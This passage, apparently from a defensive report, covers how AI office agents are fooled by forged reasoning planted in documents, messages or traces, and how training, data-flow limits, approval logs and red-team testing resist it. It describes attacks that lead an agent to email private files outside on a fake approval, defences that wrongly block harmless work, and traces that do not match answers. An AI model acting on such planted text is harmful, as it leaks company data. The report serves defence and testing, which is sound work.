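The alarm should stop the agent directly rather than only inform the model. Gupta and Tembey cite a study of Qwen3-8B that examined 634 turns in which a probe had correctly detected an injection. In 47.0% of them, the model recognised the risk in its text but then took an action that did nothing to defend against it.

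### Training models to recover

Developers can also train a model to abandon bad reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called RECAP. It starts the trace with unsafe reasoning for some harmful requests and with overcautious reasoning for some harmless ones. The model continues from there and earns a reward only if its final answer is appropriate, so it has to reject the planted reasoning.

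They trained two models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and compared RECAP with the same reinforcement learning without planted reasoning. The first three rows show how often the answers were safe.

| Test | Llama-8B, ordinary training | Llama-8B, RECAP | Qwen-14B, ordinary training | Qwen-14B, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 96.8% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Harmful requests with unsafe reasoning planted | 79.2% | 98.7% | 80.5% | 98.1% |
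| Disguised harmful requests | 72.9% | 88.8% | 77.6% | 91.7% |
| Helpfulness on harmless requests | 78.0% | 91.9% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| AIME 2024 mathematics problems | 66.7% | 70.0% | 86.7% | 86.7% |

When every harmful request in the training data came with planted reasoning, the models became worse at starting safely on their own. Very long planted passages (about 700 words) lowered both safety and helpfulness.

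Peng and colleagues also tried attacks aimed at the method. When they replaced the whole trace with harmful reasoning, the RECAP version of the Llama model still answered safely 98.1% of the time, compared with 70.3% after ordinary training. Telling the model to start again and planting the same text a second and third time hardly helped the attacker. An automated search for text that makes the model begin its reasoning by agreeing was more effective, but 88.1% of answers remained safe, compared with 71.0% after ordinary training.

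Subtler reasoning was much harder to overrule. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-ReSET* that fixed training examples from another model cover too few of the mistakes the trained model makes itself. In their method, a second model reads the trace as it forms and marks the first unsafe point. The trained model later restarts from that point and is rewarded if it ends safely.

They tested both methods on H-CoT, a set of attacks that gradually work a harmful aim into reasoning that otherwise looks benign. Two models recovered in 2.0% and 10.5% of cases when trained with RECAP, and in 23.5% and 37.0% when trained with Self-ReSET. Even the better Self-ReSET model failed almost two-thirds of the time. The comparison may be unfair to RECAP, because Zhang and colleagues trained the RECAP versions themselves on a smaller dataset.

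The training may help the office agent less than these figures suggest. The tests used plainly harmful requests, whereas emailing a price list is an ordinary task, harmful here only because nobody approved it. The model would have to doubt a false statement about the company, which this training does not directly reward.

Defence training can also make agents worse at their tasks. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) measured the effects of other methods, such as SecAlign, which trains models to ignore instructions in outside data. The original models completed 50.5% to 86.6% of their tasks, and the trained ones completed 1.0% to 80.4%. In a separate test, the trained models wrongly flagged 25% to 71% of harmless technical documents, while the originals flagged none. RECAP and Self-ReSET may not have these side effects, but their main tests did not include agents.

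### Does distrust make reasoning less useful?

Training a model to suspect text that looks like reasoning could make it discount its own genuine traces. Those traces would then be a poorer guide to its actions. Ye and colleagues add that checking its own reasoning would take the model effort.

The results for RECAP resolve the worry about effort, at least for small models. Their mathematics scores did not fall, and the 14-billion-parameter model wrote about as much text as before. But the results also give a concrete example of the worry about the trace. When Peng and colleagues replaced the whole trace with a complete argument for helping with a harmful request, the model still refused. The refusal is welcome, but anyone relying on the trace to predict the answer would have been wrong.

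RECAP rewards only the final answer, so a model can earn the reward by reasoning unsafely and then answering safely. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses similar planted reasoning but also rewards the model for safe reasoning of its own. This should make the trace and the answer more consistent.

The objection would be much weaker if models could reliably tell where text came from, since they could then distrust only outside text. One attempt, ASIDE, gives instructions and data different internal representations. In tests by Yang, Jang and Lim, no attack on a model with ASIDE succeeded more than 0.3% of the time. However, the model's accuracy on ordinary tasks was 74.7%, compared with 86.1% for a version without ASIDE. Separating instructions from data is also not quite the same as separating a model's own reasoning from an imitation.

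### Limiting what the agent can do

The software that runs tool calls does not read the forged argument, so it can refuse an action however convincing the argument is. To send a colleague a summary of one contract, the office agent needs to open that contract and email that colleague. The company could let it read only that file and email only the address the employee gave. The agent might still plan to send the price list, but the file tool would refuse to open it.

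A data-flow rule is more flexible. The company could let the agent read internal files but block all email to outside addresses once the agent has opened an outsider's document. Rahman and Kim list CaMeL, FIDES and Progent among the systems that enforce fixed rules of this general kind outside the model. They say such systems have stopped nearly all attacks on benchmarks, but attackers have repeatedly found ways around them that the designers did not anticipate.

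Forged reasoning often contains a claim that someone has already given approval. Rahman and Kim's own defence checks such claims against a log of what actually happened, which only the agent's trusted software can write to. If the model tries to skip a safety check because its memory records the check as done, the software looks for a matching entry in the log and runs the check if there is none.

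None of the reworded forgeries succeeded in 300 runs on each of three models, and the software never blocked a shortcut that a real entry supported. The forgeries failed largely because the software is designed to refuse every skip without an entry. The researchers also tested a simpler version that checked only whether the step had ever taken place, and it accepted a genuine entry for a different item. An approval in the office agent's log should therefore name the file and the recipient, and should also expire. The log protects only the decisions that the company connects to it.

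If the log contains no approval, the software can request approval from the employee. The request should show the actual recipient and attachment from the tool call, because a model influenced by the forgery may write a reassuring explanation. Employees who receive many requests will probably start approving them without reading, so the company should require approval only for actions that are hard to undo.

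Illendula and colleagues recommend monitoring tool calls as well as final answers, and alerting the user to actions that do not fit the task, such as opening a network connection while writing a summary. They also advise companies to search traces for private data, because some leaks appear only there. A company whose provider encrypts the traces cannot search them itself.

Suppose the forgery fools the office agent in spite of everything. The table shows what these limits would prevent.

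| What the forged passage makes the agent do | What can stop it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Email the price list to an outside address | A limit on recipients and files | The job may really involve sending files to that supplier |
| Act on an approval that nobody gave | A log entry or a request to the employee | The employee may approve without reading |
| Write private data in its reasoning | A filter that reads traces as well as answers | The data may be reworded or encoded |
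| Save a false claim for later jobs | A rule against saving claims from outside documents | The employee may copy the claim from the summary |
| Describe the contract's terms as better than they are | A person who reads the contract | Purchasing may rely on the summary |

The misleading summary is the hardest to prevent, because writing the summary is the agent's job and needs no extra permission. The company could at least give the agent only the text a person would see on the page, which would remove hidden passages.

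### Testing a deployment

Models differ so much in how easily forged reasoning misleads them that a company should test the exact model and software it uses, and test again when either changes.

The tester should write forgeries in the deployed model's own style. If the model's traces are readable, the tester can collect some from ordinary office jobs and have another model imitate them. If the provider hides the traces, the tester can work from summaries or older readable traces, as an attacker might. The tester should also write each forgery both in plain prose and with typed tags, to learn which feature the model responds to.

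The tests should cover several attacker positions, because a defence may protect only one route into the context.

| Position | Where the tester puts the forged reasoning | Weakness it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Visible and hidden text in a contract | The filter misses hidden text |
| Employee | A chat message | The company filters documents but not messages |
| Another agent | A report passed to the office agent | The agent trusts anything from inside the company |
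| Relay or log publisher | A plain-text trace in the history | Nothing checks who wrote the trace |

Whoever tests a defence should know how it works and try to get around it. Zhan and colleagues attacked the tokenizer defence on GLM-4.5 with six spellings prepared in advance, the best of which succeeded 26.3% of the time. The best spelling from their search succeeded 70.4% of the time. They chose the best spelling on one set of cases and measured its success rate on another, so that a lucky result would not inflate the rate.

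Each text should be tested more than once. Zhan and colleagues ran each test three to five times because the results varied, even at a setting that should make a model always choose its likeliest next token. For each run, the tester should record whether the agent planned, tried and completed the harmful action, and whether its final answer mentioned the forgery. If only the recipient limit stopped an attempt, the model is still vulnerable.

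By the Wilson formula used earlier, a company needs 381 runs without a successful attack to put the upper limit of the attack's success rate below 1%. These runs should use many different texts rather than repeat a few.

To measure false alarms, the company also needs harmless documents, including the same contracts without the forgery and documents that contain innocent reasoning, such as meeting notes or a saved agent session. The tester should count blocked jobs, unnecessary requests for approval and summaries that leave something out. If 1,000 harmless documents cause no false alarms, the true rate could still be almost 0.4%. At that rate, a company that processes 500 documents a day would get about two false alarms a day.
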